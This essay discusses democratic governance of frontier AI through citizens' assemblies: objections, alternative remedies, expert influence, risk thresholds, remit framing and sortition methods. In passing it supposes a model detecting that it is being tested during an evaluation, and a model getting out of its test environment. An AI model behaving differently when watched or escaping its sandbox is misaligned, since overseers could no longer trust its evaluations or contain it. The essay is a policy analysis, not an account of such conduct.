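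Himmelreich denies that AI creates a special demand for democratic legitimacy. Institutions may need it if they coerce people or pervasively affect their lives, but he argues that AI is always part of an institution that already has such power. A welfare office, for example, was powerful before it bought an algorithm. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that social networks and search engines could not exist without their algorithms, so there is no older institution to hold responsible. The same is true of a chatbot with a billion users. They also draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who holds that people are dominated when others set the conditions of their actions and they have no say in return. Her account better describes someone whose employer, bank and doctor all use the same model than someone who could cancel a subscription.

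The next objection is that more participation would be redundant, since democracies already have legislatures, agencies and courts. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that any law leaves many important choices open. A law requiring AI-generated text to carry a watermark, for example, wouldn't settle whether companies may replace translators with AI that watermarks its translations. Noorman and Swierstra (2023), in *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective*, add that AI influences the democratic processes that are supposed to control it. These replies show that existing institutions leave gaps, which are especially wide in the United States, where no public body has to approve a training run. But they leave open whether legislators could fill the gaps themselves.

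Participation also takes time and money, and Himmelreich thinks this causes injustice because the most marginalised people "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital". Wielinga and Buijsman take this concern seriously and recommend paying participants and involving them more in governing AI systems than in designing them, because design demands more work for somebody else's benefit. A citizens' assembly addresses the problem even better, because its organisers invite people who would never have volunteered, pay them, and ask nothing of everyone else. Organisers can also hold assemblies only for decisions that justify the expense. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, argue that democratic governance is particularly valuable where a decision affects society as a whole.

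Himmelreich's charge of moral myopia is harder to answer. He argues that popular participation has blind spots and creates moral problems of its own. Wielinga and Buijsman don't reply to this directly, and they share some of the worry, since they doubt that majority voting alone would protect minorities. The best available reply is to limit what a majority can do. Aytac would let constitutional courts review a citizen board's decision if it allegedly discriminated against a protected group or restricted free speech unacceptably. But courts give much less protection to foreigners and future generations, who may have the most at stake in frontier AI. Executives can overlook these people too, so the objection supports constraining whoever decides more than it supports leaving the decision with developers.

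The final objection is that democratisation is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt it. If a hiring algorithm discriminates against women, the remedy is to stop the discrimination, and a public discussion may not achieve that. Wielinga and Buijsman think that a process in which the affected groups are represented and have real influence would probably help, but concede that other methods might work better. They therefore rest their case mainly on how people are treated. They cite an experiment in which groups could discuss and change an algorithm's division of goods. Participants then judged the process fairer, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that the participants may just have found the algorithm's division hard to improve. The objection has less force against the argument from concentration, because that argument is about who holds power,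 and changing who holds it addresses the problem directly.

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, go further than these replies and classify eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though they accept that democratising AI may have real drawbacks. Himmelreich does not oppose democratic control either. He wants to improve the democratic quality of the agencies and executives that carry out collective decisions, and writes that the question is "not so much whether AI should be democratized but how". An assembly that advised a regulator might be compatible with that programme, but a standing network of citizen panels at every stage of AI development would not.

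### Comparing the other remedies

If concentrated power is the problem, there are possible remedies other than an assembly. The table compares them on the criteria drawn from the three arguments: authorisation, a range of perspectives and resistance to lobbying.

| Remedy | Does the public authorise it? | Does it widen perspectives? | Is it hard to lobby? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Yes, through elections | Partly | No |
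| Regulator | Yes, through a statute | Little, since most staff are specialists | No, though rules on conflicts of interest help |
| Competition law | Yes, but the resulting companies remain private | Slightly | No |
| Public ownership | Yes, through the government | Only if its managers are varied | No, and the government gains interests of its own |
| Worker representation | No, workers speak for themselves | Somewhat, within the company | Workers' pay depends on the company |
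| Citizens' assembly | Only if a law or vote empowers it | Yes | Before selection, yes; afterwards, less so |

Legislatures have the strongest claim to decide, because voters choose them and can remove them. Aytac argues against relying on them because politicians need donors, think about the next election and listen to corporate lobbyists. Politicians have a further conflict of interest over speech, since a government that controls which political posts people see can influence the voters who judge it. This second argument applies well to frontier models' behaviour, since millions of people may ask a chatbot about the party in power. It applies less well to a decision to train a larger model or delay a release, where politicians have no comparable personal interest in the result, although they may have donors who do.

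A regulator can hire specialists, inspect a developer's work and act within days. In 2023 Sam Altman and the AI critic Gary Marcus both told Congress that America needed an AI agency modelled on the one that approves drugs. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, accept that agencies may be part of the answer but note that neither man mentioned the public. A regulator still has to know how much risk the public will tolerate and for what benefit, and its specialists have no special authority on that. An assembly could advise on what level of risk is acceptable, while the regulator checked whether a particular model exceeded that level.

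Competition law would reduce concentration directly, by blocking mergers or splitting companies up. Aytac rejects this for social media because a network is valuable partly for having everyone on it. That reason barely applies to AI models, which work equally well whether or not your friends use them. But splitting five developers into ten would leave ten sets of executives making decisions that nobody authorised, and more rivals might race to develop AI faster.

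Under public ownership, the government would control the models, the computing equipment and the evidence about safety. It would then hold the developers' power as well as its own, which should worry anyone who objects to concentration. James Muldoon's proposal for "platform socialism", which Aytac discusses, would spread control among representatives of workers, consumers and communities. Aytac fears that well-resourced candidates would win the elections for those posts, and therefore favours a lottery where control over public debate is at stake. So public ownership can be combined with an assembly that supervises what the public owns.

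Workers know more about a developer than any outsider does and can have real power over it, though OpenAI's staff used theirs to bring back their chief executive. Employees whose wealth depends on the company's shares may well want it to grow faster than the public does. Aytac considers workplace democracy suitable for matters that mainly affect employees, but frontier AI affects far more people. Worker representatives could still give an assembly evidence that executives would rather withhold.

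Farrell and Han would look for a remedy in parties, unions, churches and campaign groups instead. People in lasting organisations learn to bargain with each other, remember who broke a promise and can punish officials at the next election. Their example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, 46 Muslim centres and community organisations, and 500 child-care centres. In 2023 it helped to pass an ambitious package of social legislation, although its allies had a majority of only one in the state senate. An assembly's members go home after a few weekends and have no organisation through which to punish a developer that ignores them.

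This objection is serious if assemblies would replace politics, but weaker if they would only add to it. A campaign group can make a legislature act, but it speaks for its own members, and well-organised interests tend to beat scattered ones. An assembly can show which measures a cross-section of the public would accept after hearing the arguments, and campaigners can then press for those measures.

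Concentration alone therefore supports some form of public control, and legislation and regulation are the obvious places to start. The case for adding an assembly is strongest where companies and politicians both have a private interest in the answer, or where the answer depends on values that specialists are no better placed to judge than anyone else. That case also assumes that ordinary people can judge such questions competently. Even if they can, critics such as Cristina Lafont doubt that an assembly could rightfully bind everyone else. Aytac replies that his boards would take power from unelected companies and leave the powers of elected bodies unchanged.

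### Few targets, well defended

Having few developers makes an assembly's recommendations easier to enforce. A climate assembly may want millions of households to change how they heat their homes. An assembly on frontier AI might need to change the behaviour of only five American companies, and inspectors could visit all of them in a week. Few companies own the data centres or make the chips, so governments could also apply rules to them. The advantage shrinks as open-weight models catch up, because a rule that binds five developers doesn't bind everyone who has downloaded a rival's model. Having few developers is also dangerous because it makes it just as easy for a government to enforce its own wishes.

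The same few companies hold most of the information an assembly would need, including what their unreleased models can do, how those models behaved in tests and what the companies plan to train next. An assembly that relied on their voluntary briefings would see only what they chose to show it. Many of the best-qualified independent witnesses have also worked for developers or taken their money. Landemore disclosed in her 2023 article with Sorota and Tang that she was advising OpenAI's programme on democratic input to AI. That is no reason to dismiss her argument, but it illustrates how hard it would be to find experts with no ties to the industry.

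A company that pays for an assembly can also choose the question. Farrell observes that OpenAI invited proposals on how its models should handle disputed views and public figures, which are troublesome for the company, but not on who decides on releases or who gets the profits.

Aytac's answer is to put a board of citizens inside the company. The law would require corporate directors to cooperate with the board's projects, and the citizens could see internal policies that companies normally keep secret. The company and the public would jointly fund new algorithms. Something similar could work for frontier AI. A statute could give an assembly public money and the right to demand test results, with secrecy rules for results that would be dangerous to publish.

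Only a legislature can pass such a statute, and corporate influence over legislatures was one of the reasons for wanting an assembly. Lobbying that can stop a parliament from regulating developers may also stop it from creating an assembly with real powers. But politicians sometimes hand a question to an assembly because any answer of their own would lose them votes, as Ireland's did with abortion. Politicians disagree with their donors about AI, and some disagree with their own voters, so a few may come to see an assembly as the safer choice.

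## Choosing questions that ordinary people can answer well

A legislature that set up an assembly on frontier AI would next have to decide what to ask it. Some questions about AI take years of training to answer, but an engineer has no particular advantage over a bus driver on questions about what people are willing to risk, and for what. The choice is difficult because many decisions involve both kinds of question.

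### The expertise objection

Critics of assemblies argue that members can't judge technical claims for themselves, and that whoever briefs them therefore steers them.

Suppose an evaluator tells an assembly that a new model can't help an amateur make a dangerous virus, because the instructions it gave in tests always left out important steps. A specialist would ask how hard the testers tried to get the missing steps out of the model, whether they tested a version without the usual safeguards, and whether the model might have detected that it was being tested. An intelligent accountant might ask none of these questions, because nothing in the presentation suggests them. In nineteen days of meetings, members can learn what an evaluation is, but probably not all the ways one can go wrong.

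When members cannot judge a question themselves, they have to rely on someone else's judgment. If they follow the experts, the experts have in effect made the decision and the assembly has made it look democratic, but if members go against the experts, they may well be wrong. A developer that supplied the briefing could even get public approval for something it had already decided to do, which would be worse than having no assembly.

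*Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) adds a more general argument from Klein (*Le goût du vrai*) that evidence, not voting, settles scientific claims. Science gives more weight to people who know more, while democracy gives everyone an equal voice. The public also tends to overlook that uncertainty and debate are a normal part of science, which is especially awkward for AI because experts disagree about so much of it.

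Some evidence supports the worry about steering. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 workers received tasks from either a human manager or an "AI boss". Weeks later, the researchers asked them about the use of AI in government decisions. Working for an algorithm had made little difference to their views, but factual information about the technology could change those views significantly. If information affects people's opinions of AI this much, whoever selects it can influence those opinions.

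Newig's *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* reviews 92 empirical studies and finds substantial evidence that experts influence what members recommend. Members may defer to an expert's authority or accept the way an expert frames the problem. Newig doesn't consider all such influence improper, since experts are there to inform people. The risk of undue influence is greatest when time is short, the subject is highly technical, or organisers choose the experts secretly or from too narrow a range. An assembly on frontier AI would always face a highly technical subject, and could easily face the other problems too.

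Ministers and chief executives also rely on experts, and hardly anyone thinks this should stop them from making decisions. But a minister has permanent staff who can check one expert against another, and an executive has years to learn whom to trust. Assembly members' reliance on experts is therefore a good reason to keep some questions away from them, and to choose very carefully who briefs them on the rest.

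### Four kinds of task

Xiyue distinguishes four tasks that people often group together as AI governance: setting values and tolerable levels of risk, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and reviewing conduct afterwards.

Assemblies are best suited to setting values and deciding how much risk is tolerable. Members might consider, for instance, whether a model that would speed up medical research is worth a small chance that it helps a terrorist. Xiyue's example is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose 150 members proposed ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 while respecting social justice. They didn't have to establish how fast the climate was warming. According to Ter-Minassian, they produced 149 proposals over seven sessions, with help from legal and technical experts.

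Citizens' assemblies are least suited to diagnosing incidents. If a model gets out of its test environment, somebody has to read the logs within hours and find out how it did so. A vote on the cause would be worthless, even if the organisers had chosen the voters fairly.

Emergency response is a mixed case. It requires speed but also involves value judgments, because shutting down a widely used model might interrupt hospitals as well as criminals. Xiyue suggests that an assembly could set the limits of emergency action in advance, leaving officials to act quickly within them. For example, members might decide that officials may suspend a model for three days without a court order but may not read its users' private conversations.

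Xiyue also recommends assemblies for reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately, since members can compare what was done with norms that the public shares. Trial juries already do something similar when they decide whether a driver was careless. But reviewing a developer's conduct requires knowing what happened, and only specialists can work that out from technical records, so they should finish before the assembly starts. Hindsight can also make a reasonable decision look reckless if it turned out badly. Organisers could reduce this effect by asking members to judge the decision by what the company knew at the time, before telling them the outcome.

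This sorting resembles a division of labour that the philosopher Thomas Christiano has defended, in which citizens choose the aims of a policy and experts work out the means. But people care about the means as well. A member may want developers to stop anyone from using a model to make weapons, yet object to scanning every user's conversations to do it. An assembly should therefore be able to reject a method as unacceptable, even if its members couldn't design a better one.

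### How lay groups have coped with technical subjects

Denmark has one of the longest records. From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, an advisory body created by parliament, held consensus conferences on subjects such as food irradiation, gene therapy and genetically modified food. About fifteen citizens typically spent two weekends preparing, during which they wrote their own questions and helped choose the experts who would answer them. They then questioned the experts in public and wrote a report, in which the experts could correct factual mistakes but not change the conclusions. After the first conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, parliament excluded work on genetically modified animals from a national research programme.

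The Danish panels showed that people without technical training can ask sensible questions about a technology and write a coherent report on it. The panels are weaker evidence of how much people learn, because a report written by fifteen people may mostly reflect what a few well-informed members understood. Many early members had answered newspaper advertisements, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most Danes.

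More recent juries on genome editing (making targeted changes to DNA) offer more detail. In June 2021, 23 Australians met in Canberra to consider under what conditions editing human genes might be acceptable. *Genome editing: formulating an Australian community response*, by Nicol, Rudge and colleagues, describes unusually thorough preparation. The researchers interviewed 34 experts to find out what the dispute was about, and chose jurors for their range of opinions as well as their demographics. Seven experts gave presentations and answered questions. The jurors completed surveys before, during and after the event, and the researchers recruited a control group of 21 people who did not attend.

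Most of the jurors were cautiously optimistic about genome editing. They wanted to restrict it to relieving suffering, improving quality of life and preventing childhood deaths, and they were warier of changes that future generations would inherit. Such distinctions require some understanding of the science. But the majority's views also largely matched those in earlier reports by scientific and policy bodies. A supporter of assemblies could say that ordinary people, once informed, reached the same conclusions as specialists, while a critic could say that the jurors repeated what specialists had told them. The result fits both explanations, although the experts can't have steered everyone, because some jurors still had reservations about any genome editing.

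The Australian jury's programme did not fully cover research on human embryos, so the organisers returned to it later in individual interviews and an online forum with ten of the jurors. A majority supported such research in principle if there was no suitable alternative. That conclusion deserves less weight than the others because the full jury never properly discussed the subject.

Curato, Parry and van Dijk (2023), in *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report*, studied a British jury that met for four days in September 2022 to discuss editing human embryos. The 21 jurors were people with genetic conditions or their relatives. The organisers wanted to know what patients thought, so they picked the jurors from about 100 eligible applicants rather than by lottery. The jurors generally found the process fair, and said that scientific evidence and personal stories did most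 to make them reconsider their views. The experts whom the evaluators interviewed thought well of the jurors' questions.

But Curato and colleagues also saw jurors from ethnic minorities try to raise unequal access to healthcare, with little success. One juror felt "silenced". Another put sticky notes on every draft recommendation that ignored diversity. The jury eventually agreed that all its recommendations should reflect this concern, but it might not have if those jurors had been less persistent. A group can understand the science and still fail to listen properly to some of its members. The same could happen in an assembly on AI to a member who wanted to talk about call-centre jobs while everyone else was discussing bioweapons.

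One way to make sure participants know enough is to test them. Thaldar, Townsend and colleagues (2021), in *A virtual deliberative public engagement study on heritable genome editing*, planned to have 25 to 30 South Africans discuss 15 policy questions, but only after passing an entrance exam on the reading material. An entrance exam guarantees a minimum of knowledge but turns some people away, and those who fail are likely to have had less schooling. An assembly could set a similar test at the end of the learning phase without excluding anyone. If half the members got a question wrong, the organisers would know they had explained the material badly.

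Deliberative polls allow a cleaner comparison because they survey the same people before and after deliberating. Arnesen's *Enhancing public sector AI* describes one for which researchers randomly selected 207 people from Norway's population registry. One group discussed AI in public services and the other discussed carbon capture and storage. Both groups read briefings and questioned experts during a five-hour online event. The AI group reported a significant increase in their knowledge of AI compared with the other group. Since both groups had deliberated, merely taking part in such an event can't explain the increase.

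The AI group considered three uses of AI: deciding where refugees should live, helping people back to work, and granting parole. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) found in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* that participants became more supportive of these uses overall. They may have learned that the systems were less alarming than they had imagined, or the briefing may have been slightly too favourable. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because everyone in the AI group had the same briefing.

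The Norwegian participants also rated their own knowledge, but people can feel better informed without being so. Factual questions are a better measure. James Fishkin, who devised deliberative polling and helped to run the Norwegian study, has often included such questions in polls on other subjects, and participants have generally answered more of them correctly after deliberating. But people who know more facts about a subject may still be unable to spot a flaw in an expert's argument.

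Jurors' opinions can change dramatically. *Involving a Citizens' Jury in Decisions on Individual Screening for Prostate Cancer* followed 15 jurors who considered the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. Beforehand, 71% thought the test useful and all ten men were willing to take it. Afterwards, only 31% thought it useful and one man was still willing. But the final figures come from only 13 people, and a few jurors said they lacked the information to answer the question.

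Live contact with experts may matter less than critics fear. *We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered*, from the British innovation foundation Nesta, reports a randomised experiment with 280 participants in 36 workshops on AI in public services. Everyone watched nine short videos, but only half the workshops let participants question an independent expert. Attitudes to AI shifted by 0.39 points on a five-point scale in both groups, and both rated the quality of the discussion equally highly.

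The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect, and Nesta didn't measure whether participants became better informed. The experiment also used only one expert on one topic, and a live session might matter more where experts disagree. Still, if people's opinions shift by the same amount with or without a live expert, critics should worry more about who writes the videos than about charismatic speakers.

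These cases justify some confidence that ordinary people can follow a technical subject and apply their values to it. They don't settle whether the experts who brief participants steer them, because participants move towards what experts tell them whether they are being informed or misled. A better test would be to have rival experts brief separate groups and then check whether the groups reach similar conclusions.

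### When the experts disagree about a risk

An invented example shows how far citizens can set values while experts supply the facts. A developer wants to release a new model. Independent evaluators estimate a 0.1% to 1% chance that the release would cause serious harm, and they can't agree on a narrower range. An assembly has to decide how large a chance the public should tolerate, and everyone has agreed to follow its answer.

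| Highest chance the assembly tolerates | How it compares with the estimates | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (1 in 50) | Above all of them | Release the model |
| 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | Below all of them | Withhold the model |
| 0.2% (1 in 500) | Above some and below others | It depends which evaluators are right |

If the assembly tolerates 2%, even the most pessimistic evaluator's estimate is low enough, and the developer can release the model. If it tolerates only 0.05%, even the most optimistic estimate is too high. In both cases, the decision depends on the members' values and not on which evaluator is right.

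If the members set the highest acceptable risk at 0.2%, they have done what was required of them but haven't settled whether the release can go ahead. An evaluator who estimates the risk at 0.1% would allow it, and one who estimates it at 1% would forbid it. The outcome then depends on the kind of technical dispute that the members were supposed to be spared.

They could regain some control by saying what should happen when estimates conflict. A cautious rule would require every credible estimate to be below 0.2%, so the developer would have to withhold the model. A permissive rule would require only one credible estimate to be below that threshold. Choosing between these rules means deciding whether it is worse to release a dangerous model or to hold back a safe one, and ordinary people can judge that. But somebody still has to decide which estimates are credible, and a developer would have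 a strong incentive to find a reputable expert who gives a low one.

Averaging the estimates doesn't avoid the problem. If the lowest and highest estimates count equally, the average is 0.55% and the developer withholds the model. The average falls to 0.2% only if the low estimate gets eight times as much weight as the high one. People can't use their values to decide whether the low estimate deserves that much weight, because that depends on how the evaluators did their work.

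The experts' choices also involve value judgments, such as how to define "serious harm". An evaluator who counts only deaths will report a lower chance of it than one who also counts a week without electricity. Members should settle the definition before they see any estimates.

Members also need to know what the percentage applies to. If five developers each release four models a year, and each model has an independent 0.2% chance of causing serious harm, the annual chance of at least one such harm is about 4%. Someone who would accept odds of 1 in 500 might not accept 1 in 25. The benefits also matter, since members might tolerate more risk from a model that helps to cure diseases than from one that makes better adverts.

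An assembly can't know in advance whether its limit will fall inside the evaluators' range, so along with the limit it should always recommend a rule for handling disagreement and say who should apply it.

### Briefings and witnesses

Newig found that members could reinterpret what experts told them and reach their own judgement when they had plenty of time, heard competing experts and worked with neutral facilitators. Much of this depends on decisions the organisers make before the members arrive.

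A common safeguard is an oversight group whose members disagree. It reviews the briefing, the list of speakers and the wording of the remit. For frontier AI, the group might include a developer's safety researcher, an academic who thinks the dangers are exaggerated, another who wants development to stop, and someone from a trade union. Each member could mark any sentence in the briefing they considered false or slanted. If the group couldn't agree on a correction, the briefing would include both versions, with the names of those who held each.

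A debate with one speaker on each side isn't balanced if nineteen in twenty specialists agree, because it misleads the audience. Organisers could survey specialists beforehand and tell members how many hold each view. Specialists are divided on many questions about future AI, and members need to know that too. The British embryo-editing jury handled this sensibly. Curato and colleagues report that the organisers introduced the experts as people who would show why the issues weren't settled. Each spoke for seven or eight minutes without slides, then went from table to table answering questions.

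Organisers should be wary of relying on a single "neutral" expert. Three citizens' juries on Scottish wind farms in 2013 and 2014 each heard from one, along with two speakers for wind farms and two against. The jurors and the other witnesses doubted his neutrality. The speakers in favour worked for renewable energy companies or a trade body, and some witnesses thought an obvious interest made a speaker's evidence less valuable. Organisers of an assembly on AI would be safer disclosing every speaker's employer and funding and letting members ask about both.

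Even a balanced programme reflects the organisers' idea of what matters. Some of the British jurors wanted to hear from experts on health inequality, and others from religious thinkers outside Christianity and Islam. They couldn't call new witnesses, though they could send questions to speakers who weren't in the room and receive answers the next day. This didn't help much if the list of speakers didn't include the kind of person they wanted to hear from.

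It works better for the oversight group to choose the first witnesses, because at the start members don't know what they need to find out and may pick people who agree with them. Members then write down what they still don't understand or don't believe, and choose further witnesses from a long list or propose their own. Juries in South Australia that considered whether the state should store other countries' nuclear waste did roughly this, choosing from people who had contributed to a public inquiry. An assembly on AI could also let a minority of members, say a fifth, call a witness, so that the majority can't keep out an unwelcome opinion.

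Finding witnesses takes time. The organisers of the Scottish juries approached 25 people to get seven witnesses, and although they invited several women, none could attend. An assembly that meets every few weeks can find the witnesses its members ask for between meetings, while one that meets over a single long weekend mostly has to rely on those already there.

Members may also feel that the experts are steering them. According to Ter-Minassian, some members of the French climate convention did, particularly when the experts' advice conflicted with their own priorities. This shows that they weren't passive, but they may still have given in to the pressure. Organisers can help by having the experts leave the room while members deliberate, and by appointing somebody outside the organising team to hear complaints.

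### Secret and hazardous information

Some of what members might want to know about a frontier model is dangerous to share. A detailed account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack might help a real attacker, and a description of an unfixed security flaw could let somebody exploit it. Other information, such as how a developer trains its models, is only commercially sensitive. A developer may be tempted to describe embarrassing information as dangerous.

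Members can often judge a question well without all the technical details. To decide whether a biological risk is tolerable, they might need to know that amateurs using the model completed seven out of ten steps, while those without it completed three. They don't need to know what the steps were. So the organisers could ask independent specialists with access to the full results to write a summary and answer questions about it. Members should help choose these specialists, because members will have to trust them.

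Somebody independent should also decide whether a developer's reasons for secrecy are good enough. Members should at least learn what kind of information is missing and who withheld it, because otherwise they are likely to guess. This happened on a small scale at the British embryo-editing jury. The organisers kept the jurors' medical conditions confidential, for good reasons, and some jurors complained that too few of them were living with such conditions. Curato and colleagues point out that these complaints may have rested on mistaken assumptions.

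If the missing information could change the answer, members can make their recommendation conditional. For example, they can recommend releasing the model unless the specialists find that it gives amateurs substantial help with a biological weapon. Applying the condition gives the specialists considerable power, especially over what counts as "substantial". If most of a recommendation's meaning depends on such words, the commissioning body should send the question to a regulator with full access to the evidence and ask the assembly about something else.

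### Badly framed remits

The British jurors had to decide whether there were "any circumstances" in which the government "should consider changing the law" on editing embryos for serious genetic conditions. Some reasonably asked whether this wording favoured a yes. A juror who could imagine one acceptable case in a thousand had to say yes, even though a yes only meant that the government should consider a change. The organisers had planned a simple yes-or-no vote but replaced it with a scale from 0 to 10 after discussing how divisive the vote might be. Although the jurors' answers were spread across the scale and a minority thought that the time wasn't right, a short public account, Reid-Kelly's *Should we allow genome editing of human embryos?*, opens by saying that the jury voted in favour.

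The table lists some signs of a badly framed remit, with invented examples about AI.

| Sign | Bad question | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Almost everyone would give the same answer | Should developers make AI safe? | How long a delay is worth accepting for further safety tests? |
| It assumes the disputed point | How should developers release more powerful models? | Should developers release more powerful models, and if so, on what conditions? |
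| It depends on facts that members can't check | Is this model safe enough to release? | What chance of serious harm would be too high, and what should happen if evaluators disagree? |
| It avoids the decisions that matter most | How friendly should a chatbot be? | Which decisions about a chatbot should its developer not make alone? |
| It is too broad for the time available | How should the world govern AI? | Should developers need permission to train models above a certain size? |

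A question can be too narrow. If the remit covers only how a regulator should grant permission to train a model, members who think nobody should train it have no way to say so. One way to check for this is to show a draft of the question to people on every side of the dispute and ask each whether the assembly could give the answer they would want.

Existing legislation can be a good source of questions because it turns general worries into specific proposals. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* asked 202 people across the United States and 52 from Colorado to consider the proposals in a Colorado law. The law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. Participants could discuss what a company owes somebody whose application an algorithm has rejected, without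 first agreeing on where AI is heading. But members who consider only what is in a bill can't point out what it omits, so the remit should leave room for additions.

Members should also be free to criticise the question. The British jurors worked around theirs by drawing up conditions for any change in the law, including fair access to treatment. Those conditions are probably more useful to a government than the vote, since they specify what a new law would have to contain.

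## Choosing members when a technology affects the whole world

Even when the question is well framed, an assembly's answer depends on who its members are. A hundred Americans deciding whether developers need permission to train larger models might worry about losing a lead over China. If the hundred members were drawn from the whole world, about four would be American, and the rest might worry more about bearing the risks while others take the profits. Organisers therefore have to decide who counts as the public before they invite anyone. This is difficult for frontier AI because companies in two countries build nearly all the leading models, while people almost everywhere use them.

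### Everyone affected, or everyone bound by the law

One principle is that everybody affected by a decision should have a say in it. If a model released in San Francisco helps somebody make a virus, people in Lagos may fall ill, so the principle would give them a say in the release. The Global Assembly was a 2021 climate assembly with members from around the world. Its *Why this, why now?* applies the principle to global decisions in general and argues that the people affected should take part from the beginning.

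But being affected by a decision doesn't always give someone a right to make it. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the example of a woman with four suitors. Her choice matters a great deal to all four men, but none of them gets a vote. Similarly, a start-up that goes bankrupt because OpenAI releases a better product has no right to veto the release.

The principle is also hard to apply, because nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it has been made. The philosopher Robert Goodin concluded that a consistent version would include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which on most subjects means nearly the whole world. That seems absurd for most laws, but much less so for frontier AI. A harder problem is that people have different amounts at stake. A call-centre worker in Manila may lose her job to the next model, while a retired farmer may hardly notice it. An equal lottery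 ignores this difference, and weighting it would require someone to measure each person's stake.

The rival principle gives a say to the people bound by a law, because the state can punish them for breaking it. This fits existing institutions better because a legislature can give power to an assembly of its own citizens without asking any other country, and it usually has a list of those citizens.

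This principle leaves out people who suffer the consequences of a law without having to obey it. Even if everyone bound by a law had a say in it, Congress could let American developers take a risk that falls mostly on foreigners. The principle is also little help where no law applies, as with most decisions about training in the United States. A developer's terms of use do bind its users, but if those count as law, more than a billion people have a claim to take part, and the two principles include nearly the same people. Some AI laws also apply across borders. The European Union's AI Act binds American companies that offer models in Europe, although Americans can't vote there.

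A vote can't settle which principle for choosing members is right, because somebody would first have to decide who may vote. The better choice probably depends on the assembly's powers. If its conclusions are to have legal force, a state has to grant it, and the members should come from the people that state governs. If the assembly only advises on a danger that crosses borders, for example on how large a chance of catastrophe to tolerate, there is little reason to leave anyone out. A national assembly could also hear witnesses from abroad, but they would not have a vote.

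### From 23,034 letters to 158 members

In an ideal lottery, everyone in the chosen population would have the same chance of serving, and everyone drawn would serve. Because people can refuse, organisers hold one lottery to decide whom to invite and another among those who volunteer. British Columbia, which asked an assembly in 2004 whether to change its voting system, kept unusually complete records of both lotteries. The figures in the table come from *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), by the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform.

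| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Received a letter | 23,034 |
| Volunteered | 1,715 |
| Received an invitation to a selection meeting | 1,441 |
| Attended a meeting | 964 |
| Won a seat in the draw | 158 |

The province's election agency drew 200 names to invite from the voters' list in each of 79 districts, half men and half women, with ages matching the district's census. So few of these 15,800 people replied that the organisers had to send thousands more letters. The voters' list also left out residents who weren't citizens, although the province's laws applied to them too.

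Many countries have no usable national list of residents, so organisers first draw places and then people within them. If a town of 100,000 is ten times as likely to be drawn as a town of 10,000, and each town drawn receives the same number of invitation letters, every resident of either town has the same chance of getting one. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) develops algorithms for dividing letters among towns and tests them on data from Germany's citizens' assembly on nutrition.

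About 7% of the British Columbians who received a letter volunteered, and they weren't typical. The rate was 11% among men aged 56 to 70 and less than 3% among women over 70. People over 70 made up 14% of the adult population but only 7% of the volunteers. The organisers could see this skew because they knew everyone's age, but they couldn't see how much more the volunteers cared about voting systems than the 93% who didn't volunteer.

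Such a hidden skew could be large in an assembly on AI. Suppose 10,000 people receive invitations and 2,000 of them are enthusiastic about AI. If 15% of the enthusiasts and 5% of everyone else accept, the overall rate is 7%, as in British Columbia. But the pool then contains 300 enthusiasts and 400 others, so enthusiasts make up 43% of the volunteers but only a fifth of the public.

Quotas for age, sex and schooling would not correct an excess of AI enthusiasts among volunteers if enthusiasts were equally common in every such group. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) finds in a simulated population that filling quotas in the usual way is unfair to groups without their own quota. It proposes estimating how likely each kind of person is to volunteer, and giving volunteers from reluctant groups better odds in the final draw. That works only for kinds of reluctance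 that organisers can estimate. A simpler remedy is to ask volunteers what they think of AI and set quotas for those views that match a good opinion survey.

British Columbia's final draw was easy to follow. At each selection meeting, the organisers put the names of people who still wanted to serve into sealed envelopes, then drew one man and one woman for each district. The provincial cabinet later approved two more members from the pool, both Aboriginal, which partly made up for the lack of an Aboriginal quota.

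### Fair chances within quotas

Drawing envelopes from a hat becomes impractical when a panel has to meet many quotas at once, but algorithms can help. Suppose half of a country's adults are graduates, but a pool of ten volunteers contains eight graduates and two non-graduates. The organisers want a panel of four, with two seats for each group.

Suppose eight graduates and two non-graduates volunteer for a four-person panel, and quotas reserve two seats for each group. Both non-graduates are certain to serve, while each graduate has a 25% chance. Without the quotas, every volunteer would have a 40% chance, but there would be a one-in-three chance that the panel contained no non-graduates. Organisers therefore have to give up some equality in volunteers' chances of selection to get a panel that resembles the public.

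Overlapping quotas make the chances of selection more unequal. Suppose the panel must also have two men and two women, the non-graduates are a man and a woman, and six of the eight graduates are men. One male and one female graduate must then fill the remaining seats. Each male graduate has a one in six chance, and each female graduate has a one in two chance.

Quotas make some inequality in volunteers' chances of selection unavoidable, but a good algorithm adds no more. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) describes an influential method, published in *Nature* in 2021, that makes those chances as equal as the quotas allow. As Flanigan and Volić explain, the program starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and calculates how likely each should be to make volunteers' chances as equal as possible. It then searches for another panel that would make them more equal, and repeats this until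 no such panel exists. Organisers used Panelot, a free website that offers such algorithms, to draw 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025.

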